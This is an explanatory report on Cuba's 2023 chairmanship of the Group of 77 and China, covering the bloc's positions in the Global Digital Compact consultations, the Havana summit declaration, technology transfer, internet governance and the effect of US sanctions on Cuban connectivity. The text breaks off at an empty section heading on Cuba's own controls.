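# Cuba's 2023 chairmanship of the Group of 77 and China and its position on digital technology and AI

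## Cuba's year as chair of the Group of 77 and China

The Group of 77 and China ("the Group") is a coalition of 134 developing countries that agrees common positions at the United Nations. A different country chairs it each year, and Cuba did so for the first time in 2023. Digital technology was an unusually large part of that year's work. Governments began consultations in New York on the Global Digital Compact ("the Compact"), a UN agreement on digital cooperation that world leaders adopted in September 2024, and Cuban diplomats spoke for the whole bloc. The Group's leaders also held a summit on science, technology and innovation in Havana in September 2023 and issued a declaration. In its statements and the declaration, the Group asked for much the same things: a narrower gap in access to technology, easier transfer of technology to poorer countries, a leading role for governments in setting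 the rules, an end to sanctions and monopolies, and an equal say over artificial intelligence.

Several of these demands also involved Cuba's own dispute with the United States over the embargo, which was by then six decades old. It therefore matters whether a Cuban official was speaking only for Cuba or also for the other members in any given statement.

### How the Group works

Seventy-seven countries founded the Group on 15 June 1964, at the close of the first United Nations Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva, and it kept the number in its name for historical reasons as more countries joined. The Group of 77 describes its purpose as promoting the shared economic interests of "the countries of the South" and strengthening their position in UN negotiations. In a 2022 account of itself, it counts 133 member states plus China. The Chinese government maintains that it supports the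 Group without being a member, as DW reported in *G77 summit in Cuba calls for new global order* (2023), so the Group issues statements as the "Group of 77 and China".

A member country chairs the Group for one calendar year, and the post rotates among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The members' foreign ministers elected Cuba by consensus, according to The Diplomatic Times' *CUBA Takes Over Presidency Of UNITED NATIONS Group of 77 +China Coalition* (2023). The chair's diplomats prepare drafts, coordinate the members' comments and read out the result, with help from a small permanent secretariat at UN headquarters. They cannot commit any member to a position. The Group decides by consensus, so a sentence stays in a common text only if no member maintains an objection to it. When a Cuban diplomat reads a statement "on behalf of the Group of 77 and China", it gives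 the agreed position of all the members, including Fiji and Saudi Arabia.

Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024) estimates that between ten and thirty states are active in the Group's work, while many of the others have too few diplomats to follow everything. A common text can therefore be vaguer than any one member would like, because all of them have to accept it, or harsher than most would have written, because most took little part in drafting it. Global Observatory remarks that the membership may not broadly share language as strong as "replicating a pattern of modern colonialism". Cuba's foreign minister had used a similar phrase when Cuba took over the chair on 12 January 2023, accusing a few financial institutions of replicating "their modern colonialism scheme" (Rodríguez Parrilla, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Bruno Rodríguez Parrilla, Minister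 of Foreign Affairs*, 2023).

When the General Assembly debated the US embargo against Cuba on 1 November 2023, Uganda's deputy permanent representative, Godfrey Kwoba, spoke for the Group in Cuba's place, according to the Group's list of statements for the year. Cuba presumably stepped aside because a country arguing its own case is poorly placed to speak for the other members.

### Who held the chair

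Pedro Luis Pedroso Cuesta, then Cuba's permanent representative (ambassador) to the UN in New York, took over the work of chairing the Group in January 2023. He had held the same kind of post in Geneva from 2017, according to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of Cuba Presents Credentials*. Gerardo Peñalver Portal, Cuba's First Deputy Foreign Minister, often spoke for the Group and is commonly described as its 2023 chair, though this is a simplification.

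On 13 February 2023 Cuba's Council of State released Pedroso from the New York post and made him ambassador and special representative, with the sole task of coordinating the chairmanship. It also named Peñalver permanent representative while he remained First Deputy Minister. Both decisions appear in the Gaceta Oficial de la República de Cuba's *Gaceta Oficial No. 18 Ordinaria de 21 de febrero de 2023* (2023). Pedroso still appeared as permanent representative in the Group of 77's list on 16 March. Peñalver gave his first listed statement on 27 March, and from 11 April Pedroso had the title "Chair of the Group of 77".

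From then on the two men shared the work. Peñalver delivered at least eleven of the Group's statements between late March and mid-October, on subjects from taxation to disaster risk. Pedroso took the meetings on development finance and presented the Group's position paper on the Summit of the Future, the 2024 meeting at which leaders were to adopt the Compact. Cuba itself was the chair, so whoever led its delegation could use the title. DW wrote that Cuba's president, Miguel Díaz-Canel, "currently chairs the organization", and in January 2024 Uganda's president greeted Cuba's vice president as chair (Museveni, 2024, *Address by H.E. Yoweri Kaguta Museveni, President of the Republic of Uganda*).

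### The consultations on the Compact

The idea of a Compact came from *Our Common Agenda*, a report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres published in September 2021. The president of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Claver Gatete of Rwanda, to lead the talks as "co-facilitators". Eneström and Gatete (2023) sent governments a first timetable on 16 January, with an opening meeting on 30 January and then ten full-day "deep dives", each on a single theme.

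Pedroso spoke for the Group at the opening meeting, and at least half of his speech was about procedure. In *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, Pedroso Cuesta (2023) said that small delegations could not attend a large number of whole-day meetings, and asked for early notice of the themes and enough time between sessions for members to coordinate. He wanted hybrid meetings so that ministries at home and experts from bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union could take part remotely. He also insisted that the talks remain a "Member State driven process throughout", whatever companies and civil society contributed, and warned that taking part did not mean accepting the other proposals in Guterres's report.

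The Group also asked for the Compact to build on existing forums, among them the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The Tunis Agenda, the 2005 outcome on financing and internet governance, gives governments, companies and civil society separate roles. By September the Group's leaders had gone further and made it a principle that the Geneva and Tunis texts should guide digital cooperation.

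Pedroso raised substantive issues only at the end. The list included the digital divide, disinformation, technology transfer, technological monopoly and unilateral economic measures, but not artificial intelligence.

The co-facilitators met some of these requests. In a letter of 22 February, Eneström and Gatete (2023) cut the ten sessions to eight, named the themes and promised guiding questions in advance. They gave the Group less than it had asked for on hybrid meetings. Companies and civil society groups could make statements remotely, but the letter offered governments a link to "observe", so ministry experts in distant capitals could apparently watch but not speak.

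The Group's 134 governments still had little time to agree on a text for each session. Going by the dates on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page, the letters with the guiding questions went out only five to eight days beforehand. The sessions also shrank from six hours to three, and the last four took place over two days. Shorter meetings presumably suited small missions, but civil society organisations complained in a protest letter published by APC (2023) that the cut left them less opportunity to take part.

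| Date in 2023 | Theme | Speaker for the Group |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Digital inclusion and connectivity | Gerardo Peñalver Portal, First Deputy Foreign Minister |
| 13 April | Internet governance | Cuban delegation |
| 24 April | Data protection | Cuban delegation |
| 8 May | Human rights online | No statement on the Group's list |
| 25 May, morning | Artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies | Adiel Guevara Rodríguez, Third Secretary |
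| 25 May, afternoon | Digital trust and security | Mercedes de Armas García, Minister Counsellor |
| 14 June, morning | Global digital commons | No statement on the Group's list |
| 14 June, afternoon | Sustainable Development Goals | No statement on the Group's list |

The three gaps are hard to explain. Perhaps nobody posted the texts, the members had no common position, or the Cuban mission had too few people. On 14 June the mission was also speaking for the Group at a meeting on the programme of a different summit.

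The co-facilitators closed this phase on 1 September with a summary of the issues. Eneström and Gatete (2023) called the sessions "the foundation for further deliberations" in *Global Digital Compact Issues paper*. In October Zambia replaced Rwanda, so one of the two co-facilitators still came from a member of the Group. According to the letters of early 2023, negotiations were expected from the end of that year, but governments held two more rounds of consultations in February and March 2024 and began negotiating in April.

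As chair, Cuba set out what the Group wanted before there was a draft of the Compact to negotiate. Cuba's vice president, Salvador Valdés Mesa, handed over the chair to President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda on 21 January 2024, at a summit of the Group in Kampala. Odyek and Kashaka described the handover as a symbolic ceremony in *Count on our support, Cuba tells Museveni as he chairs G77+China*. Uganda held the chair during the months of negotiation and when world leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024.

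### The Havana summit

Rodríguez Parrilla announced the summit on the day Cuba took over, and the reasons he gave centred on the pandemic. He said developing countries had access to 24 doses of COVID-19 vaccine per 100 inhabitants, against almost 150 in the richest countries, and that a "club of countries" owned most of the patents, technologies and research centres. He argued that the members should pool their scientific capacity before the next pandemic. The summit later produced the Group's highest-level text of the year on digital technology, but it started out largely as a response to a failure in public health.

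The theme also suited the host. Cuba had developed its own COVID-19 vaccines, which is rare for a poor country, and Guterres congratulated Cuba on this in his speech.

The leaders met on 15 and 16 September. Rodolfo Benítez of the Cuban foreign ministry counted 1,300 participants from 116 countries, including 31 heads of state or government, according to *MINREX*, a report by Cuba's state news agency, Prensa Latina. Those are the host's own figures, but DW also named many presidents, including those of Brazil, Argentina, Colombia, Venezuela, Angola and Mozambique. China sent Li Xi, a senior Communist Party official.

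In his opening speech, *Statement by H.E. Miguel Díaz-Canel Bermúdez, President of the Republic of Cuba*, Díaz-Canel Bermúdez (2023) asked his guests to forgive an "austere summit" in a country under blockade. He mainly argued that knowledge had become private property. He said that ten economies held 90% of the patents in advanced digital production and 70% of the exports, citing the UN's industrial development agency, and that ten manufacturers had made 70% of the COVID-19 vaccines. He called patents "part of a neoliberal theology" and complained that the US government blocked Cuban researchers from scientific websites. He said the North had arranged the world to suit itself for centuries, and it was time for the South "to change the rules of the game".

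The speech may not fully represent the Group's view. The Group lists it as a statement by the president of Cuba, but lists his address to a UN summit in New York three days later as a statement "on behalf of the Group of 77 and China". The declaration that the members agreed in Havana also differs from the speech in content, and does not mention neoliberal theology. In it, the members accept that intellectual property rights should promote innovation, and ask only for the use of the flexibilities that international law already allows. They also reject unilateral sanctions without naming any country.

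The Compact was being prepared for the Summit of the Future, and in *Science, Technology, Innovation ‘Can Forge Solidarity, Solve Common Problems’*, Guterres urged the members to "play a leading role" in it because new rules for technology "cannot just be written by the wealthy and the privileged". He also counted on them to press the interests of developing countries after his advisory body on artificial intelligence had reported.

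On the second day, the leaders approved the 47 paragraphs of the Group of 77's *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023). They also named 16 September the day of science, technology and innovation in the Global South, as China Daily reported. Ten days later, in *Carta de fecha 26 de septiembre de 2023 dirigida al Secretario General*, Pedroso Cuesta (2023), special representative and coordinator of the Cuban chairmanship, asked the UN to circulate the declaration to all its members. The UN issued it on 28 September as document A/78/393, under thirteen items of the General Assembly's agenda. This placed the declaration in the UN's records, but the Assembly did not vote on it or endorse it.

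### What the Group's texts weigh

The Group left three kinds of text on digital matters in 2023, and none of them binds anybody, not even the members.

An oral statement at a thematic session is the least formal kind of joint position. The Cuban mission had about a week to get members to agree on it, and a diplomat as junior as a third secretary might read it out. It was useful because the co-facilitators were collecting views for their summary and could not easily overlook a statement made on behalf of 134 countries.

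The Group also sent a written submission to the Compact process. The 73-paragraph paper is undated but was submitted by October. Its length allows for exact wording that drafters can copy or reject, so it is usually the better source for what the Group meant by a demand.

The Havana Declaration has the most political authority, since it was issued in the name of heads of state and government, and diplomats can quote it for years as the agreed position. It is the least specific about digital technology, because its 47 paragraphs also cover pandemics, climate change, development aid and the brain drain. Its authority is limited, however, because the 2023 meeting was not a South Summit, the Group's supreme decision-making body. The first two South Summits were held in Havana in 2000 and Doha in 2005, and the third in Kampala in January 2024, where Cuba gave up the chair.

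## The digital divide and the demand for technology transfer

The Group's least controversial demand was to close the digital divide, the gap between and within countries in access to digital technology and in the ability to use and profit from it. Hardly any government opposes that aim, but governments disagreed about what richer countries should do about it, and above all about technology transfer, which means passing equipment, know-how and rights to use technology to those who lack them.

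### What the Group meant by the divide

The Group used "digital divide" to refer to several gaps. The simplest is in internet access. At the first thematic session, on 27 March 2023, Peñalver said that 96 percent of the world's offline people lived in developing countries. In October the Cuban delegation, again speaking for the Group, told a committee of the General Assembly that 2.7 billion people were offline. *The Global Digital Compact* (Correa, Danish and colleagues, 2023) traces that figure to an estimate that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had published almost a year earlier, in November 2022.

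In November 2026 ITU (2026) estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, were using the internet, which leaves 2 billion offline. That is roughly 700 million fewer than four years earlier, although ITU revises its estimates every year and the two figures are not strictly comparable. The share of offline people who live in poorer countries has barely changed. ITU's 2025 report again put it at 96 percent, according to Developing Telecoms. That percentage makes the divide look larger than it is, because most of the world's people live in those countries. Rates of internet use are a better measure, and they still differ enormously between richer and poorer countries.

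| ITU's estimates for 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly mobile broadband traffic per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

The Group's view of the digital divide also included people who have a connection but can't do much with it. Its written submission, *G77 and China inputs to the Global Digital Compact discussions*, cited weak devices, slow connections and prices that users cannot afford. The Group wanted the Compact to define the quality of access in terms of speed, stability, cost, language, training and local content, and to address the gaps between men and women, young and old, and urban and rural areas. By this standard, a farmer with a cheap phone, an expensive data plan and nothing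 to read in her own language still lacks adequate access, though ITU counts her as online.

At the session on data protection on 24 April, the Cuban delegation also described a "data divide". Citing a 2021 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, it warned that developing countries could become "mere raw data providers" to a few global platforms. For example, when someone in a poor country uses a search engine or a payment app, the company behind it can collect the records, store them abroad and turn them into advertising or new products, some of which it sells back to the same country. Unless that country has data centres, analysts and firms of its own, it earns little from the data. The delegation therefore asked for help building the capacity to store and process data, and mentioned competition and tax policy as further remedies.

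The comparison with raw materials is imperfect, because copying data does not use it up and users generally get a free service in return. But if the Group was right about who captures the value, connecting more people will not close the data divide and may widen it, because every new user adds to the data that the large platforms hold.

### The argument for transfer

Across its texts, the Group implicitly argues that technology drives development, but that access to it is very unequal and markets will not close the gap by themselves. In its view, richer countries therefore owe poorer ones technology, finance and training.

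Few governments dispute that technology drives development. The leaders in Havana described science, technology and innovation as "pillars, enablers and catalysts" of growth, and the UN General Assembly agreed in substance in its resolution of 19 December, *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2023). Peñalver had been more careful in March, when he called digital technologies tools rather than ends in themselves and said they could be powerful "under favourable conditions". A clinic without nurses, for example, gains little from a fast connection. This is a reason to combine transfer with training and finance, as the Group did, and to doubt that equipment alone would achieve much.

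The inequality is also real, though it is shrinking for basic access. ITU reports that in 2026 landlocked developing countries and small island states met a common affordability target for the first time, with a basic mobile data plan costing no more than 2 percent of average income. But 5G has hardly reached the poorest countries. The divide tends to reappear with each new technology, so a fall in the number of people offline does not necessarily mean it is closing.

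The claim about markets is harder to assess. Hundreds of millions of people have come online since 2022 without any new transfer mechanism, and the global median price of a mobile data plan has fallen to 1.2 percent of average income. But the median in the least developed countries is still 6.1 percent, three times the target. The people still offline are disproportionately poor and live far apart, so companies have the least reason to serve them. The evidence supports the Assembly's statement that innovation for the poor "is not always addressed by markets", but not a much stronger one. The Group also accepted a role for markets. In its submission, it asked for public-private partnerships and for regulation that would attract investment, and said only that "deliberate interventions" might be necessary to bring costs down.

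Even so, much of the gap arguably has domestic causes. ITU estimates that 97 percent of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network. The remaining 3 percent is about 250 million people, so even if all of them are offline, around seven in eight of the world's offline people have coverage. They stay offline because phones or data plans cost too much, they lack the skills, or they see nothing online worth the money. Their governments have a good deal of control over phone taxes, competition between operators, and schools.

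Peñalver conceded part of this. His list of causes included expensive equipment, poor digital skills and "the need to improve regulatory frameworks", alongside technological monopoly and unilateral sanctions. Many developing countries also still invest less than 1 percent of GDP in research, even though the developing world's share of the global total has risen steadily for two decades, as Carlos Correa noted in the South Centre's *International Day of Science Technology and Innovation for the South* (2025). Correa heads the centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up.

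The objection is strong against the idea that people would come online if rich countries handed over network technology, but it is weaker against the rest of the demand. A data plan can take 6 percent of income because incomes are low, whatever the regulator does, and a poor government has less to spend on teaching digital skills. Domestic policy also explains much less of the data divide, where a handful of foreign companies hold most of the relevant technology. On balance, the evidence supports finance and training for basic access, and it supports technology transfer most strongly in the more advanced fields.

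The argument is weakest where it moves from poorer countries' need for technology to richer countries' obligation to provide it. The Group relied partly on promises that richer countries had already made, especially on development aid. The aid record gives this some support. In December 2023 the Assembly noted with concern that aid for science and technology in the least developed, landlocked, small island and African countries had stayed at about the same level for a decade. The Group also appealed to "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development under which all states share a duty but richer ones must do more. In climate talks, much of the case for that principle rests on the history of emissions, but nobody has shown that rich countries caused the digital divide in the same way.

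The demand is also hard to meet in practice. Companies own most of the technology in question, so governments cannot simply hand it over. A government can pay for licences, share the results of publicly funded research or press its companies to transfer their technology, but these methods are slow and expensive. The Group addressed its demands to "developed countries", a term that excludes China, one of the world's largest holders of digital technology. It treated help from China and other technologically strong members to the rest as "South-South cooperation", which the leaders in Havana agreed to strengthen without making specific requests of any member.

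### What the Group asked for

The Group's most ambitious request, in paragraph 32 of the submission, was for a "dedicated international mechanism on technology development and transfer" for developing countries. The UN already had a Technology Facilitation Mechanism, made up of a task team of UN agencies, an annual forum and an online platform called 2030 Connect. These help people exchange information and advice, but they do not give anyone the right to use a patented product. A new mechanism would have had to do more, but the Group did not say what, who would run it, who would pay for it or which technologies it would cover.

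The Group also proposed an international technology framework in both of its main texts. The framework would give developing countries "preferential access" to advanced technologies, build their capacity to produce, end "discriminatory restrictions" and direct research towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Preferential access could mean lower prices, easier licences or earlier delivery. In October the Cuban delegation spoke of transfer on "concessional and preferential terms", which suggests that price was at least part of it.

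Even so, the wording was timid, probably because 134 governments had to agree on it. In the submission, the Group asked only that the Compact "consider and evaluate the need for" such a framework, and in paragraph 39 of the Havana Declaration the Group recognised that one "should be considered". Uganda's Godfrey Kwoba repeated the proposal on the Group's behalf in February 2024. He called it a "concrete measure" but still asked only for its "consideration", and he left out the part about discriminatory restrictions.

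In paragraph 23 of the declaration, the leaders went no further on intellectual property than the flexibilities already in the law. The best known is the compulsory licence, by which a government allows someone to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. This suits medicines, which a competent manufacturer can often copy once the legal barrier is gone, better than digital technology, where much of the value lies in source code, trade secrets, data and experienced staff that a patent licence does not provide. In its submission, which contains nothing on patents, the Group encouraged the use of digital public goods such as open-source software, open data and open AI models, which anyone can use without negotiating a transfer.

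The Group's requests for money were more conventional. It wanted long-term, low-interest loans from international lenders for digital infrastructure, and aid not tied to particular projects. In paragraph 32 of the declaration, the leaders urged developed countries to provide "new, additional, and predictable resources" but did not specify an amount.

### "Voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms"

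Developed countries usually answer such demands by saying that transfer must be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. This means the owner of a technology decides whether to share it, and the owner and recipient agree on the price and conditions.

This position is defensible. Companies invest in research because they expect to control the results, and they may stay away from countries that force them to share. Forced transfer also tends to work badly, since the recipient needs the owner's engineers as well as the drawings. But the formula describes what already happens in any commercial sale. A poor country with few alternative suppliers can always buy technology on terms the seller accepts, and the Group wanted to improve those terms.

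Diplomats care about the phrase "on mutually agreed terms", as a change to one sentence in 2023 shows. In paragraph 11 of the Havana Declaration, the Group's leaders recognised, following a UN report on sustainable development, that technology transfer to developing countries "will be critical" to reaching the 2030 goals. Three months later, the General Assembly put almost the same sentence into its December resolution but added "on mutually agreed terms" after "developing countries".

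### The silence procedure of August 2023

Disagreement over technology transfer had already contributed to a breakdown in preparations for the Summit of the Future. Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia were leading talks on which subjects the summit's main text, the Pact for the Future, should cover. The decision was meant to be procedural, but according to the Stimson Center's *Unpacking the Scope of the Summit of the Future* (2023), governments began fighting over substance, with technology transfer among the most contentious subjects.

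A July draft, which Dodds (2023) published as *Draft UN Decision for the scope of the Summit for the Future*, referred to "mutually agreed" technology transfer and to gaps "between developed and developing countries". The United Nations' *Draft decision (rev.3)* (2023), dated 15 August, referred instead to "voluntary technology transfer on mutually agreed terms" and to gaps "among and within countries". Both changes went against the Group. Adding "voluntary" put a second condition on transfer, and dropping "between developed and developing countries" removed the wording that made clear who should transfer technology to whom.

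Leendertse and Gertze (2023) put this draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would pass unless a delegation objected by the deadline three days later, 6 p.m. on Friday 18 August. In a letter of 17 August, the Group reportedly objected to the conditions on technology transfer.

Others also objected to the draft, or were at least unhappy with it. In a letter of 30 August, Leendertse and Gertze reported that delegations had broken silence on six of its 24 elements: multilateralism, the Rio principles, climate and the environment, peace and security, science and technology transfer, and global shocks. They did not identify who had objected to what. Some delegations complained that the draft did not mention unilateral coercive measures, the UN term that the Group uses for sanctions, and others wanted changes on human rights and gender. The Group firmly supported the Rio principles, so the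 objection on that point probably came from a developed country.

The element on bridging digital divides through a Global Digital Compact, next to the one on technology transfer, met no objection. Within three days, governments could agree on this goal but not on one clause about how richer countries should help.

Leendertse and Gertze then removed all 24 elements, including the 18 that nobody had opposed, and kept only the chapter titles. IISD reported that the Assembly adopted this version without a vote on 1 September. The cuts removed the word "voluntary", which may have been the Group's aim, but they also removed every reference to technology transfer.

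Three weeks later Cuba's foreign minister, Rodríguez Parrilla, complained on the Group's behalf that some countries "pretend to impose a kind of 'veto'" on important issues. The complaint is a little awkward because a silence procedure gives every delegation something close to a veto, and the Group used that power too if it did send its objection.

### What the Group got

The talks on the Compact itself disappointed the Group again. Eneström and Gatete did not mention technology transfer in their summary of the 2023 sessions, and Kwoba protested the following February that the Group had "repeatedly" asked for it.

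In the final text, governments did call for partnerships to provide developing countries with finance, training and "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". The clause omits the word "voluntary", but this is a minor concession at most, since terms that both sides have agreed are hard to describe as compulsory.

The South Centre's *Advancing International Cooperation under the Global Digital Compact* (2025), by its researcher Danish, concludes that the Compact does not oblige developed countries to transfer technology or provide training. Governments called for public and private funding for training, but Danish describes this as "only a call without material commitments". The provisions Danish sets out include neither the dedicated mechanism nor preferential access. The South Centre serves developing countries and would have had every reason to point out any binding promise.

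The leaders in Havana had also made promises that did not depend on richer countries, and they kept the easiest one. They named 16 September as a day for science in the South and took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which on 9 January 2024 proclaimed an international day, according to South-South Galaxy's *International Day of Science, Technology and Innovation for the South* (2025). The Group marked it with an event at UN headquarters in 2025.

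A more useful promise was to revive the Consortium on Science, Technology and Innovation for the South (COSTIS), through which members were supposed to run joint research projects. In the declaration, however, the leaders only reaffirmed an earlier decision to resume its work and urged members to "evaluate and outline strategies" for making it function. It is unclear whether COSTIS has done anything since.

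The leaders also agreed to request a high-level event on science and technology, focused on action for developing countries, during the Assembly's 80th session, which began in September 2025. This request probably led to the joint meeting that the Assembly and the UN's Economic and Social Council held on 5 May 2026, which lasted just under three hours. According to the programme in UN Web TV's *Joint Special Meeting under the theme "From Digital Inclusion to Innovation* (2026), the agenda covered both the difficulties of developing countries and youth entrepreneurship, a priority of the Council's president. The organisers hoped for better understanding, partnerships and policy recommendations, but did not list technology transfer among the intended outcomes.

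## Who should govern digital technology: states, companies and the question of sanctions

The Group also asked for changes in who makes the rules for digital technology, because a country can receive equipment without having any say in the rules that come with it. It wanted governments to lead through the UnitedNations, no country or company to control the core of the internet, and an end to sanctions that cut people off from technology. Cuba had an obvious interest in ending sanctions and, as a one-party state with a telecommunications monopoly, also had an interest in governments taking the lead.

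### Governments and "stakeholders"

Diplomats call rule-making "multilateral" when governments negotiate with one another, each with an equal vote or an equal chance to block consensus. They call it "multistakeholder" when companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. The internet's naming system is multistakeholder. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses, and governments advise its board but have no vote on it.

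The Group wanted something closer to a multilateral system, though not a pure one. Its submission insisted on a "States-led process" for the Compact (paragraph 1) and asked for UN-backed internet governance, with all states taking part and "a multi-stakeholder approach as set out in the WSIS outcomes" (paragraph 42). The reference to the WSIS outcomes matters most, because under the Tunis Agenda public policy is the sovereign right of states, companies look after technical and economic matters, and civil society contributes mainly at community level. The submission also said that stakeholders must observe national laws (paragraph 15) and that states have a sovereign right to set their own rules for internet use, "in conformity with international law" (paragraph 52). Under this scheme a company could help design a technical standard and speak at a UN forum, but each government would decide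 what people in its territory may do online, and the company would have to comply.

The Cuban delegation had set out the same position on behalf of the G77 at the thematic session on 13 April 2023. The group called the UN the "main channel" for global internet governance and defended each country's right to choose its own model. It also complained that nobody had really implemented "enhanced cooperation", a phrase from paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda.

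The phrase "enhanced cooperation" was a compromise reached in Tunis in 2005. At the time, the US government still had to approve changes to the internet's master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .cu, and many other governments wanted an equal role. The negotiators could not agree on a new body, so they recognised a need for enhanced cooperation that would let governments act "on an equal footing" on international public policy, but did not say what form it should take. Two UN working groups later tried to work that out, and both finished without agreed recommendations. The Tunis text also excluded day-to-day technical and operational matters from enhanced cooperation, but the Cuban delegation left out this limit when it cited the paragraph.

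The argument for the Group's position is mainly about fairness. Multistakeholder meetings are open to everyone in principle, but a large technology company can send a team to all of them, while a small African ministry may struggle to send one person. At the UN, that ministry's government at least has the same formal standing as the United States. Governments can also claim to represent their populations, which no company can, although the claim is weaker for those that do not hold free elections.

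The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, received the opposite advice from its outside experts in August 2023. The Freedom Online Coalition Advisory Network's *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023) warns about a shift from the multistakeholder model to multilateralism. The advisers argued that the multistakeholder model had kept the internet open and stable, including during the pandemic. They also complained that the talks took place in New York among generalist diplomats, and that officials were treating engineers as just another part of civil society. In their view, the UN was also making decisions so quickly and unilaterally that authoritarian governments could use the process to "advance their dangerous internet governance agendas".

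The advisers were criticising UN Secretary-General Guterres's policy brief of May 2023 and the way the UN was running the process, not responding to the Group. They agreed with the Group that the process was too fast and that existing bodies should not be duplicated, including the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss policy. Their evidence is good on the technical running of the internet but is much less useful on who should set rules for data or social media platforms, where companies have a direct financial interest in the result.

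Some civil society organisations took the Group's side on this point. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* came from a coalition that includes Third World Network, IT for Change and Oxfam International, and that consulted communities across the global South. Its members rejected multistakeholder governance on an "equal footing" because, in their view, it had entrenched corporate power. They accepted that governments have a legitimate role and wanted to build on the WSIS texts. But they also wanted a system founded on human rights, with a "strong and central role" for civil society, which the Group's submission does not mention by name. Organisations can therefore share the Group's complaint about large technology companies without wanting to hand those companies' power to governments.

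### Monopoly and "containment"

In paragraph 11 of the submission, the Group held that no single country or stakeholder, or small group of them, should monopolise or control the internet's "core infrastructure". Mercedes de Armas García, a Cuban diplomat, had made the same point at the session on digital trust and security on 25 May. According to the G77's *Statement on behalf of Group of 77 and China* (2023), she added that the UN had "a crucial role to play" in dealing with the issue.

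The Group did not define core infrastructure, and the strength of its claim depends on what the term covers. If it means the domain name system, the United States gave up its formal oversight in 2016. When Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains in 2022, ICANN refused, which suggests that a body outside government control can protect a state from being cut off. It is less clear that ICANN could resist an order from Washington, because it remains subject to American law. If core infrastructure also includes cloud computing and the largest platforms, the concentration is much harder to deny, because a few American companies dominate both in most of the world outside China.

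The Group's wording on states was sharper. It said in paragraph 12 of the submission, and again in paragraph 10 of the Havana Declaration, that states with "monopoly and dominance" in information technology should not use it for the "containment and suppression" of other states' legitimate development. It named no state, but the obvious target was the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Most of the Group's members have no chip industry that such restrictions could hold back, but they might still worry about the precedent.

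The sentence's meaning depends largely on the word "legitimate". The US government defended its chip controls as a way to slow China's military, and the Group offered no test for distinguishing a security measure from an attempt to hold back a competitor. Read literally, the sentence would also restrain China, which makes much of the world's telecommunications equipment.

### Sanctions and the Cuban case

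The Group objected to unilateral coercive measures on several grounds. In paragraph 27 of the submission, it said that they harm developing countries' "ability to connect to the Internet". The leaders in Havana said in paragraphs 8 and 9 of the declaration that these measures severely impede science and technology and have "devastating impacts" on human rights. De Armas said that they undermine digital trust. She did not explain how, but a hospital that runs on foreign software, for example, has good reason to distrust it if another government can order the supplier to stop supplying it.

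Cuba is a useful test case because few countries have been under sanctions for longer. The US embargo bars American companies from most trade with the island unless they have a licence, and it covers foreign goods with more than a small share of American content. Telecommunications is a partial exception. Congress allowed telephone services in 1992, and the Obama administration later let American companies offer internet services, sell phones and computers to Cubans and build communications links. In 2016 Google used this exception to make a deal with ETECSA, the Cuban state telecommunications monopoly, to place servers on the island.

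The embargo affected what Cubans could do online, but it did not forbid them to connect. Cubadebate's *Estados Unidos y la guerra digital contra Cuba, una breve historia* (2024), an opinion article in a Cuban state outlet, lists Zoom, Google Earth and free Microsoft downloads among more than 200 services and apps that Cubans could not use. The count comes from one side of the dispute, and companies may block more than the law requires, because checking which Cuban customers they can legally serve costs more than the market is worth. Cubans lose access either way. But Cubadebate also puts the number of Cubans online at 7.5 million, more than 70 percent of the population. That share is about the world average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sanctions stop people from connecting.

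In one clear case, the US government opposed a physical connection to Cuba. The operator of ARCOS-1, an undersea cable system in the Caribbean, wanted to add a landing station at Cojímar, near Havana. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends the FCC Deny Application*, a committee known as Team Telecom advised the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, to refuse in November 2022. Converge Digest reported that this would have been the only working direct commercial cable between the two countries.

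Shepardson (2022), in *U.S. Urges Rejection of Undersea Cable Connection to Cuba*, reported for Reuters that the committee objected because ETECSA would own and control the landing station. Matthew Olsen, a senior Justice Department official, cited the "counterintelligence threat" from Cuba and its partners. CircleID's *Justice Department Recommends That FCC Deny Proposed ARCOS Cable Segment* (2022) presents the argument that the cable would have benefited ordinary Cubans and fitted Washington's stated policy of expanding their internet services.

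The episode only partly supports the Group's complaint. The recommendation came from a security review of a cable licence and was not based on the embargo, so it was not strictly a sanction, although it had a similar effect. Cuba's own arrangements also contributed, because the committee said it was worried about a state monopoly over the landing point. The Group condemned monopolies over the internet's core infrastructure but did not mention the national monopolies that some of its members run.

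By 2026 sanctions were probably doing more damage through the electricity supply than through any rule about the internet. Cuba.cu's *¿Cuál es la situación actual de los servicios de telecomunicaciones en Cuba?* (2026) reports, citing ETECSA, that a recent collapse of the national grid put more than 80 percent of the company's mobile base-station sites out of action and cut internet traffic by as much as 58 percent. ETECSA blamed inflation and a fuel shortage caused by an "energy siege", but it also admitted that much of its fixed-line equipment was obsolete. Washington was still adding sanctions that summer, and in AP's *Cuba says US sanctions are blocking its efforts to open the economy* (2026) Cuba's UN ambassador asks why, given that Cuba had passed the sort of reforms the US had demanded. The loss of power reduced Cuba's "ability to connect", but it is difficult to say how much of that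 was due to sanctions and how much to an ageing grid and years of low investment.

### Cuba's own controls

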